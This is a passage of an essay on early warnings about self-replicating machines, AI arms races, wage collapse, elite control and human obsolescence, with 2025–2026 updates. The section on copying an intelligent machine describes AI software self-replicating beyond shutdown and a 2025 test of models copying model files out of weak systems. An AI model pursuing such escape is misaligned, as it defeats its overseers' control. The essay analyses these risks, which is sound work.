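Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume all life on earth. If a machine copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing else slowed the process, its descendants could do this in about two hours. But machines drifting on the wind from a single site would take about a month to get round the world, and a shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower. The most important limit is heat, because taking living things apart and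 building machines out of them releases a great deal of it. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some twenty months to finish, and faster ones would produce more warming and be easier to detect.

These limits are more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. Someone who released the machines in thousands of places at once would largely avoid the month's delay. Freitas also thought an accident very unlikely, because designing machines that could live on any kind of plant or animal would take long, deliberate work.

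Drexler later withdrew much of the warning, calling the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). Runaway copying is physically possible, but he and Chris Phoenix had argued that machines that don't copy themselves can make things more simply and efficiently, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering that grey goo would require. He wished he had described a desktop factory from the start and picked a less catchy name. In an interview for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he again said that his proposal did not include a universal assembler able to make anything.

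Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. Drexler's argument from incentives does not cover someone who wants to cause destruction, but that person would have to do all the difficult engineering without help from an industry that used the same machines.

### Copying an intelligent machine

Grey goo needs no intelligence and could kill people without ruling them. Joy's claim about robots, by contrast, was that once an intelligent one existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species" that made improved copies of itself. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* that faster chips need not become smarter, let alone start to reproduce.

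To copy itself, a physical robot would need motors, metals and chips, and the factories that make advanced chips are among the most complicated ever built. Machines would have to run much of the economy before they could reproduce without human help.

Software is much easier to copy. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, considered runaway copying on them a lesser problem because at worst it takes down a machine or a network. That was reasonable for the viruses of 2000. A program that could plan would be a more serious problem, since switching off one computer would not stop it if copies were running elsewhere. It would still need expensive hardware that belongs to somebody, so its numbers could not double every 17 minutes for long. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the necessary skills in 2025, it found that leading models could rent computers and copy a model's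 files out of a weakly protected system, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping their copies running. Models have become far better at long software tasks since then.

### Why rivals build what they fear

By 2004 Drexler thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology amid economic and strategic competition. Joy had already called an arms race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) "perhaps the greatest risk", because such races are hard to end. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy said investors kept funding these fields because "they don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong.

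Suppose a company worth $5 billion can earn $1 billion from a product that has one chance in a thousand of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it goes ahead. Holding companies liable for all the harm they cause would not solve this, because no company could pay for the destruction of the living world.

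Joy's historical example was the atomic bomb. American scientists started building it because they feared Hitler would get one first, but continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, as the first test was close. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

Warwick imagined an automated war in which the more intelligent system wins. Each side would then have a reason to make its system more intelligent and to let it act without waiting for a human, since the delay could lose the war. De Garis expected rivalry between the United States and China to have this effect. He argued that neither defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in designing intelligent robot soldiers. He also thought that artificial brains would become the world's largest industry and that its economic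 momentum would be very hard to stop. He listed both points among the Cosmists' arguments for building artilects, so an opponent's claim that nobody can stop the race can also give the builders an excuse for joining it.

A simple game shows how two rivals can end up with an outcome neither wants. Countries A and B each decide whether to build a dangerous machine. In the table, A's score comes first, and higher scores are better.

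| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B reasons the same way. So both build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if neither had built.

This result depends on the payoff of 4 for building alone, which assumes that the machine will serve whoever builds it first. Suppose instead that both countries expect the machine to escape its owner's control, so that building alone is worth only 2. Each country then does better to hold back if the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to build. They can stay safe without sacrificing anything, as long as they trust each other. Persuading rivals that superintelligence would endanger its own makers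 could therefore do more to slow a race than persuading them that it would endanger other people.

The game also leaves out people who want the machine for its own sake. De Garis's Cosmists would build artilects even if they had no rivals, and Joy thought scientists' curiosity was part of the pressure to build. An agreement between reluctant competitors would not be enough to stop people with these motives.

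### Brown and Duguid's reply

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. John Seely Brown had directed PARC, the Xerox laboratory where engineers developed much of the modern personal computer, and he and Paul Duguid had written a book on the social side of information. They agreed that Joy's questions were important, but objected that he predicted the course of each technology as though nothing around it would react. Joy saw "no plan, no control, no brakes", and they thought he had overlooked the brakes that society provides.

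They had good examples of forecasts that failed in this way. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted home nuclear power and cars with reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and suspicious shoppers turned against it. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and cleaning up after it got into other crops was costing hundreds of millions.

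Brown and Duguid compared Joy's warning about self-copying machines with the forecast of Thomas Malthus, the eighteenth-century economist who expected population to outrun food. Malthus's reasoning implied a population 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Brown and Duguid argued that copying always depends on an environment, which people can change, as they did with sanitation and quarantine. To shrink a population of machines that doubles each generation, people would have to destroy or starve more than half of each generation. They added that exaggerating a threat also does harm. Malthus's forecast helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor, and fear of new technology could make civil liberties look like a luxury.

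Brown and Duguid's doubts about intelligent machines have aged much worse. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had settled on a rating of zero out of five for the possibility that robots would eventually displace people. They too were extrapolating, from slow past progress, and did not foresee machines that learn from huge amounts of text.

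Brown and Duguid presented Joy's remedy as scientists of good conscience refusing to do dangerous work, but his essay had also called for relinquishment under international inspection, which is a social response on a very large scale. He doubted that it would come in time, because a breakthrough in self-copying might be as sudden as the cloning of the first mammal, and people who waited to see the harm might then have lost their chance to act. In the 2003 interview excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, he said that the technologies "won't stop themselves" and that people should give "the good guys a head start". By then he had written two book manuscripts on the subject and published neither. He thought the world no longer needed the first, a warning, and he was not satisfied with the remedies in the second.

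Brown and Duguid largely agreed with Joy that people must act, and they hoped that warnings like his would help to prove him wrong. Their strongest examples involve visible harms and products that shoppers could refuse, and an arms race offers neither. Even their own history of nuclear power includes countries that built reactors mainly because their neighbours had. They were right that society can slow a technology down, but a country that fears falling behind will be reluctant to do so.

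### Racing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 governments were openly calling AI a race. The White House titled its July AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. That January a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model that came close to the best American ones despite American limits on chip exports. De Garis had correctly predicted which two countries would compete, although companies were leading the work in both, as Joy would have expected.

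Competition also affected safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might loosen its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to disclose the adjustment publicly. This resembles the reasoning in the table, where holding back makes sense only if the rival does the same.

Anthropic lost the US military's business to other companies because it limited military use of Claude. A firm can evidently hold back alone if it accepts such a loss, but its refusal does not stop a customer from going elsewhere. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic could increase what a firm loses by holding back. If AI makes AI research faster, a developer that pauses for six months may fall behind by much more than six months' work.

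Governments have not always behaved as Warwick and de Garis predicted. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Automating that decision would be the most dangerous case of the automated defence Warwick described. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let the chip company Nvidia sell its powerful H200 processors to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a country determined to stop its rival from catching up would be unlikely to sell it the hardware, so Joy's commercial pressure explains the decision better than de Garis's military momentum.

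## People without work or power under the owners of machines

Moravec, Kaczynski and Hibbard each described a way that people could also lose their livelihoods and their say in politics, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. An obedient machine protects whoever gives it orders, but most people might own no important machines.

### Moravec's market argument

Moravec's comparison with the South American marsupials was part of an argument about prices. In the passage that Joy quoted, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive their prices "beyond human reach". A family, for example, cannot pay as much for a field as a company that wants to cover it with solar panels. People die out because they can no longer afford the necessities of life, without any robot attacking them.

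Workers would become unable to support themselves only if wages fell and the cost of living rose or fell more slowly. Wages would fall because no employer will pay a person more than a robot costs for the same work. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected robots to make manufactured goods extremely cheap, but robots cannot manufacture more land, so the cost of living might not fall as fast as wages.

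In an invented example, a robot that does one worker's job costs $40,000 a year. This cost halves every ten years, and so does the price of the goods and services a person needs, because robots provide them. The rent on the land that feeds and houses one person doubles every ten years as robot companies bid for it.

| Year | Highest possible wage | Goods and services | Rent on land | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
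| 0 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | –$3,000 |
| 30 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $16,000 | –$13,500 |

By year 20, someone who has only their labour to sell cannot afford to live, even working full time. Robots also need space and energy, so higher land prices would raise their cost, but they do not need farmland for food. People who own the land they live on pay no rent and still have $2,500 left in year 30. Anyone who owns more land than that grows richer as rents rise.

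Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* sets out a modern version of the argument. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace people in all work. The essay uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, in which L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L. If c is 0.1, and labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, wages fall by about 7 per cent. Ten such doublings cut wages in half.

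Better technology can offset this. In the example, A would have to rise by about 7 per cent with each doubling to keep wages steady. Epoch AI thinks AI could speed up invention enough to sustain that rise for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how efficient production can become. The essay's guess is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. According to the essay, people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

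Restrepo (2025), an economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reached a milder conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He also assumes that a worker can earn no more than it would cost to do the job with computers, but in his model people earn more on average than they did before AGI. His result differs mainly because he lets computing power grow without limit, with no fixed supply of land to hold the economy back. Whether Moravec's people starve therefore depends heavily on how scarce land and energy become.

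Even in Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. Later it produces 10,000 and they receive 90. Their income has risen by 50 per cent, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the owners of computers receive nearly everything else. Workers could live comfortably in this economy and still have very little influence over it.

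### Taxing the robot industries

Moravec wanted governments to tax the robot companies and give the money to everyone. He thought the United States could do this through Social Security, its public pension system, by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He also mentioned that James Albus, who headed automation research at the National Bureau of Standards, had proposed giving all citizens shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

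Suppose in year 30 of the example the robot industries make a profit of $200,000 for each person in the country. A 10 per cent tax would pay everyone $20,000, which covers the $13,500 shortfall and leaves $6,500. By year 40, on the same trends, the shortfall would be $30,750. The same tax would still cover it if profits had grown by at least 54 per cent; otherwise the rate would have to rise. Rents go up in the example because companies can afford to pay more, so profits might well keep pace with rents. A tax on land rents would follow the rising cost of living more closely.

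The remedy costs little in this example, but somebody has to keep collecting the tax. Moravec relied on only humans having the vote, which he called "one of the very few advantages humans retain". Companies also had to obey the law, so he proposed building it into their software, with clauses that made honest companies band together against rogue ones. They also had to stay within reach of the tax, and a place that taxed too heavily would drive them away. When Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, asked whether the industries' greed was controllable, Moravec suggested international rules to protect countries that could not protect themselves.

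Moravec did not think any of this was guaranteed. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Charles Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people designed it. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book, describes companies that people own "only nominally".

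*The Age of Robots* also contains a serious objection to its own remedy. To win customers, the companies build ever more accurate models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Companies that can steer what people buy may also be able to steer how they vote on taxes. The built-in laws would have to forbid this, and voters might not notice if the laws failed.

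Moravec thought a majority with free time, good communications and democracy would never put up with a few hereditary owners. He pointed out that industrial workers had eventually won shorter hours and higher pay. But people without jobs would lack those workers' power to strike. His examples of societies living comfortably on other people's labour were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had spread their oil wealth widely among citizens within a generation. These countries are good evidence that governments can support people whose work they hardly need. But ruling families hold most of the power there, and the foreign workers, who correspond to the robots in his comparison, do not share the wealth on the same terms as citizens.

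### Kaczynski's elite

In the second half of the passage about drifting into dependence, Kaczynski supposed that people keep control of the machines. An ordinary person might control a car or a personal computer, but "a tiny elite" would control the large systems. He thought this was already true in 1995, but expected two changes. Better techniques would give the elite more control over everyone else, and the elite would no longer need other people's work, so the masses would become "a useless burden on the system".

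The fate of everyone else would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might make sure that everyone had food, a healthy upbringing and a wholesome hobby, and send anyone who was dissatisfied for "treatment". Kaczynski thought people living this way might be happy but would not be free, and compared them to domestic animals.

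People whose work is no longer needed are not necessarily a burden. In the tax example, supporting the whole population takes a tenth of the industries' profits, so the elite would need only mild generosity to pay for it. Kaczynski gave no reason to expect a ruthless elite. The burden would be heavier if land became as scarce as Moravec feared, because every person would then occupy space that the owners wanted for something else. The elite's goodwill also might not last, since a kind elite could have cruel successors, and nobody else would be able to remove them.

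Daily life under Kaczynski's kindly elite would be much like life in Moravec's long retirement, since in both machines do the work and people live on payments. But Moravec's retirees set the tax that funds their payments and can vote to raise it, while people under Kaczynski's elite can only ask for more. Retired people today are not domestic animals, so the loss of freedom in Kaczynski's account must come mainly from the elite's control rather than from the lack of work. Kaczynski left out the possibility that the public could own or govern the large systems, as it would own the industries under Albus's plan. He would presumably reply that the elite's better techniques of control would prevent this.

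### Equal intelligence and equal rights

Hibbard gave a reason why democracy itself might not survive. He began with the social contract, the idea that people accept common rules in return for peace and cooperation. In Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century version, rulers and subjects had different rights. Since then most countries have abolished slavery, many have replaced monarchs with elected governments, and public schooling and welfare have spread. Hibbard thought this trend towards equality arose because people are roughly equal in intelligence and have evolved social feelings and a strong sense of when somebody is cheating.

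Superintelligent machines would end the rough equality of intelligence. They would also lack evolved social feelings, so their designers would decide what they valued. Because Hibbard thought intelligence was the ultimate source of power, he expected the machines' values to become the main influence on any new social contract. Whoever chose those values could decide how everyone else lived, so he wanted the public to regulate them.

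History suggests that equal intelligence is not enough to produce equal rights. Slaves were as intelligent as their owners, and the subjects of absolute monarchs were as intelligent as today's voters. If people gained rights because rulers came to need them, as the argument about gradual disempowerment implies, machines could reverse that trend by making people unnecessary, even if the machines were not superintelligent.

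Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Soldiers have sometimes brought down their rulers by disobeying. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robot soldiers that reliably followed orders would have attacked. Hibbard cited Future Combat Systems, a $127 billion project to automate and network the battlefield, which he called the largest in US military history. The army cancelled it in 2009, but armies have continued to automate.

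Hibbard thought the danger of rule by a human elite would be greatest if an intelligence explosion came soon after the public first noticed intelligent machines, because those who controlled the machines might control the world before voters had agreed on any rules. He hoped that technical problems, and the time a machine would need to learn about human society, would delay the explosion.

Hibbard also expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, causing "100% unemployment" just when they could make everyone wealthy. He noted that official forecasts were very different. The trustees of Social Security expected American productivity growth to slow from 2.8 per cent a year to 1.6 per cent by 2013 and stay there until 2079. On that assumption the system's fund would run out by 2041, so some people wanted to raise the retirement age, while Moravec wanted to lower it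 to zero. Hibbard suspected that politicians avoided the subject partly because they feared ridicule.

Hibbard listed the decline of "a dependent and idle population" as a threat separate from total unemployment. Such unemployment is a disaster only if people have no other income, but the threat of decline would remain even if everyone received a pension. Hibbard did not say how the decline would happen, and he also listed more time with family and friends as an opportunity. Moravec was more cheerful, arguing that hunter-gatherers in good country had lived much like the idle rich and that stress caused more harm than leisure. Dependence is probably a more serious political problem than idleness, because people with time to organise still risk losing their income if they annoy whoever pays it.

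### The economists' objection

Most economists would reply that people have wrongly predicted mass unemployment for two centuries. Machines took over much of the work in farming and weaving, but people found new jobs and average wages rose. People who fear mass unemployment seem to assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue for optimism about wages. In their model of a competitive economy, automation that reduces labour's share of income at first raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive, but lowers them beyond a certain point. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries have not reached that point. By their calculation, labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They still expect the decline in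 labour's share to cause social and political problems.

New work has replaced old work because people could do the new jobs and machines could not. In a talk titled *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so while human labour was scarce. He expects AI to raise wages until automation reaches some threshold, after which wages could collapse suddenly. He also points out that the present tax system depends on people having income from work. Governments that adopted Moravec's remedy would therefore need a new source of revenue just as they had many more people to support.

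Some economists answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines do every job better, it may be worth hiring people to free the machines for what they do best. This is true, but comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine does a person's daily work in one minute and costs $6 an hour to run. Hiring the person for a day saves a minute of machine time, so the employer will pay at most ten cents.

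The economists' objection therefore fails if machines can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, if companies can build enough machines cheaply, and if the resulting wage is too low to live on. When machine time is scarce, the work of the person in the example is worth more. If high demand raised the price of a minute of machine time to $100, a day's work could pay $100. The objection could also fail for a while if jobs disappeared faster than people could learn new ones.

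*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that if AI completely replaces human labour, all economic power will pass to the AI's owners. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) adds that a small elite will accumulate the wealth if ownership is concentrated, and proposes taxing AGI or paying everyone a basic income. Concentrated income follows easily from these assumptions, but the conclusion that the owners would also gain political power requires a further one, such as Hibbard's intelligent weapons or governments that no longer need their citizens.

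*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* also predicts that the economy would suffer because people without wages could not buy things. Moravec had imagined an extreme case in which robots filled warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. If owners needed customers, they would have a selfish reason to share their wealth. But Moravec observed that the owners would still have money, which they could spend on land, energy and more machines. They could keep the economy running for their own purposes without selling anything to the poor.

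### Jobs in 2026

So far, the economists' objection has held for employment as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. AI models improved very quickly over that year. This is evidence against the prediction that mass unemployment would come as soon as machines could do difficult office work, but Moravec and Hibbard were writing about machines that could do every job, including physical ones.

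*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises a Stanford study of payroll records. In June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more people. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was in wide use.

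Research from the regional Federal Reserve banks in the US is consistent with this. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, because people who lost or left jobs were taking longer to find new ones. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attributed about half of the overall fall in the chance of finding a job since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. In January 2026 the Dallas Fed calculated that even if every job missing among young, highly exposed workers had left someone unemployed, the total unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

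*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. This is consistent with the Stanford finding, since a graduate who cannot get work as a programmer may take a different job. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms using AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

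The Stanford researchers suggest that AI is better at knowledge people can write down than at knowledge they gain through practice. This would explain why experienced workers have kept their jobs while beginners struggle to get started. If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of people with the experience that AI lacks, which would give them another reason to automate.

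## The loss of human values and of humanity's place

If governments taxed the robot industries as Moravec proposed, everyone might live comfortably in a world run by machines. Some opponents would still have objected, because they thought even peaceful and generous machine supremacy would be a loss.

People could lose at least three things in such a world. What they value, such as love, music and humour, might vanish. They might merge with machines and stop being human. Or they might lose control of their own future, which many people think humanity has a right to. Each loss could happen without the others. If kind machines governed while people still made music and fell in love, people would have lost only control. If everyone freely chose to become a machine, nobody would have taken control from them, but there might be no humans left. If people died out and machines succeeded them, what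 people value would survive only if the machines valued it too.

### The children of our minds

Moravec thought of robots as humanity's offspring. In *Mind Children* he argued that people pass on culture as well as genes, and that machines would eventually carry on the culture without the genes. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the claim that genes, after competing for four billion years, "have finally outsmarted themselves", and that "the children of our minds" will now flourish. Moravec expected people to benefit from the robots' work for a while and then fade away, as elderly parents do.

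Joy thought that "the robots would in no sense be our children" because a robot's existence would probably not resemble a human one in any way we understand. He was writing about people who download their minds into machines, but the remark applies at least as well to robots that were never human. He did not develop the claim into an argument, but he described what he would miss by ending his essay with a scene from the film *Manhattan*, in which Woody Allen lists what makes life worth living, including Groucho Marx, the *Jupiter* Symphony, Cézanne's apples and pears, and a girl's face. Joy thought people find the essence of their humanity in caring for such things, whereas a robot could store a recording of the symphony without caring about it.

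Parents can raise children who do not carry their genes, so Moravec was right that biology does not settle the matter. Machines have also inherited more human culture than Joy expected. The language models of 2026 learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss Mozart at length. But a model that has learned to write like people will write lovingly about Mozart whether or not it cares about him, so its words are poor evidence on Joy's main point.

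The comparison with children also fails because having a child does not bring other families to an end. Moravec's robots would replace everyone's descendants, including those of people who never agreed to the robots' creation.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil hoped that people could avoid being replaced by becoming machines themselves. Joy quotes Danny Hillis as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

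Moravec had described how the change might work. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the real layer and the program. When the patient feels no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive because the pattern of the mind would survive. However, the surgeon could run the same program on two computers. The two resulting people would soon have different thoughts, and they could not both be the patient.

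In a 2001 manuscript of *The Artilect War*, de Garis doubted that merging with machines offered a middle way between the Terrans and the Cosmists. By his figures, if someone added a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain, the human part would do less than a billion-trillionth of the processing, and the Terrans would see the result as an "artilect in human disguise". He reasoned that if he himself grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, his old self would be overwhelmed, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and treat it as his own child.

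The amount of processing done by added parts is a poor measure of how much of a person remains. A laptop already does arithmetic billions of times faster than its owner, but the owner still decides what to calculate. De Garis's conclusion follows only if the added parts also determine the person's goals. That could easily happen if they were much more intelligent than the brain they were meant to assist.

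### Fukuyama, McKibben and Bostrom

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote mainly about biotechnology, but his argument extends to machines. He held that all humans share an essential quality, which he called "Factor X", and that it gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He thought emotions were at least as important to human dignity as reason, because people's purposes and values come from their emotions. A machine that reasoned perfectly but felt nothing would lack much of what he wanted to protect.

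Fukuyama also thought that giving up the idea of a special human dignity would be dangerous. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, thought Fukuyama feared that if enhanced people appeared, infants, disabled people or unenhanced humans in general might lose some of their moral status. Bostrom answered that one group can gain moral status without another losing it. He argued that Western societies had already extended it to men without property, women and non-white people, and could extend it again to beings of "flesh or silicon".

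Bostrom was right that giving machines moral status takes none away from humans, but giving them votes does reduce humans' share of political power. Suppose a country of 100 million voters gives the vote to a machine that can copy itself once a day, and each copy can do the same. After 27 days there would be 134 million machine voters, and the human citizens would have lost their majority, even though they had as much dignity as before.

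The environmental writer Bill McKibben feared that life would lose meaning. In *Enough* (2003) he argued that running a marathon is worth doing because it is hard, so someone whose parents had engineered them to run without tiring would miss the point of it. By the same reasoning, much human effort might seem pointless once machines did everything better. This fear seems exaggerated, since millions of people still enjoy playing chess even though no human can beat the best programs. But people also value being useful to others, and a doctor who went on studying medicine for pleasure after machines had taken over every patient would lose that.

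In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) replied to the charge that technology would make people inhuman: "The important thing is not to be human but to be humane." He argued that human nature includes tribalism as well as empathy, and that Hitler was a human monster. He wanted to preserve compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person, wherever they are found. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the human body or genome is valuable in itself, but it does not answer Joy, because a world of machines might have none of those qualities. Bostrom accepted that superintelligence was a special case, and thought its builders should have to argue convincingly that launching it was safer than the alternatives.

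### What Terrans and Cosmists owe each other

De Garis called himself a Cosmist but tried to argue passionately for both sides. He thought the Terrans' fear of difference had evolved because unfamiliar things, such as a snake in a cave, were often dangerous. Terrans would say it hardly matters whether their fear is well founded, because if billions of people are afraid of artilects, the fear itself makes their lives worse, and a ban would remove it.

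This argument justifies too much, because it would also allow people to drive out neighbours of another race whom they fear. De Garis suspected that the same instinct plays a part in racism. A ban on building artilects would be easier to defend, since it would not drive anyone out, but it would still need a better reason than fear, such as evidence of danger.

De Garis gave a more sympathetic version in 2008, predicting that Terrans would be horrified to see their own children become artilects. He had earlier imagined parents who choose genes that give their child an IQ 100 points above their own and then can barely talk with the child, which would be a real loss even for tolerant parents.

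The Terrans' complaint that Cosmists are selfish is stronger. Anyone who builds an artilect risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Moving the work to a distant planet would not remove that risk, because the artilects could come back. De Garis's Terrans also point out that nobody can calculate the risk. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people would mean 80 million deaths on average, about as many as died in the Second World War. This differs from the risk that drivers impose on strangers, which a Cosmist could cite in reply, because the public sets the rules for driving and shares the benefits, and no driver can kill everyone.

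De Garis still thought that the Cosmists had the better case. In its strongest form, their argument is that human life is valuable because people can understand the universe, create things and feel awe. An artilect could do all this far better, and for billions of years rather than about eighty. If human lives are worth having, such lives should be too, and preventing all of them would be a "cosmic tragedy". Refusing to build artilects would not keep humanity safe forever, since 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct. A Cosmist could add that few people wish our ape ancestors had stopped human evolution to protect their own place.

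De Garis calculated that an asteroid-sized artilect could do as much processing in a second as 10³⁰ human brains do in a lifetime, but this is evidence of the artilect's value only if it is conscious. The Cosmist case also gives little reason to hurry. If artilects could flourish for ten billion years, waiting 1,000 years would take up only a ten-millionth of that time. The wait would be worthwhile, even to a Cosmist, if it reduced the chance of building something worthless by more than one in ten million.

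### The predicted war

De Garis expected the two sides to fight. In his 2001 story, the public turns against artilects after a disaster, perhaps household robots poisoning their owners, and governments ban them. A few hundred Cosmists then build a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. When the Terrans discover it and threaten to destroy it, the Cosmists threaten the earth with their own weapons. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize power in a worldwide coup and begin killing Cosmists, who have prepared for the attack.

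De Garis did not think the details of this story mattered much. The story illustrates how deep he thought the disagreement was, since each side would see the other's victory as worse than mass slaughter. Terrans would kill millions to save humanity, and the most ruthless Cosmists would give up a billion human lives for one artilect. De Garis took the subject seriously. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asked himself whether his own work made him a monster.

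The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues had similar fears about genetic engineering. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they warned that posthumans might consider ordinary humans fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first. Bostrom replied that people would probably differ by degrees instead of forming two camps. He added that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, but laws and institutions hold society together. His reply is convincing for modest enhancements but less so for de Garis's implants, which would multiply a brain's processing power enormously in one step.

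Even so, deep moral disagreement does not usually lead to war. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills millions of children, but very few of them take up arms. De Garis also thought that most people would feel drawn to both sides, and people with divided sympathies are less likely to start a war.

His prediction of billions of deaths comes from a graph that shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and then continues the curve to the late twenty-first century. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, deaths grew 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, doubling about every 21 years. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill around 9 billion people, or nearly everyone alive, which is consistent with his prediction.

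Three wars in two centuries are weak evidence for a trend. De Garis's graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. The graph also implies that a major war in the 2020s would kill about a billion people, yet no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many as the Second World War did. A nuclear war could kill billions, so his number is not absurd, but he expected any major war late in the century to be that deadly. The graph is also not evidence that a war will happen or that artilects will cause it.

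### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", a term modelled on "racist" for someone who treats other forms of life as inferior merely because of what they are.

The charge is partly fair. According to the *FAQ*, a being's moral status may depend on such things as whether it can feel, is a person and can make moral choices. Bostrom thought its species should matter much less. If a machine could suffer, ignoring its pain because it was made of silicon would be prejudice.

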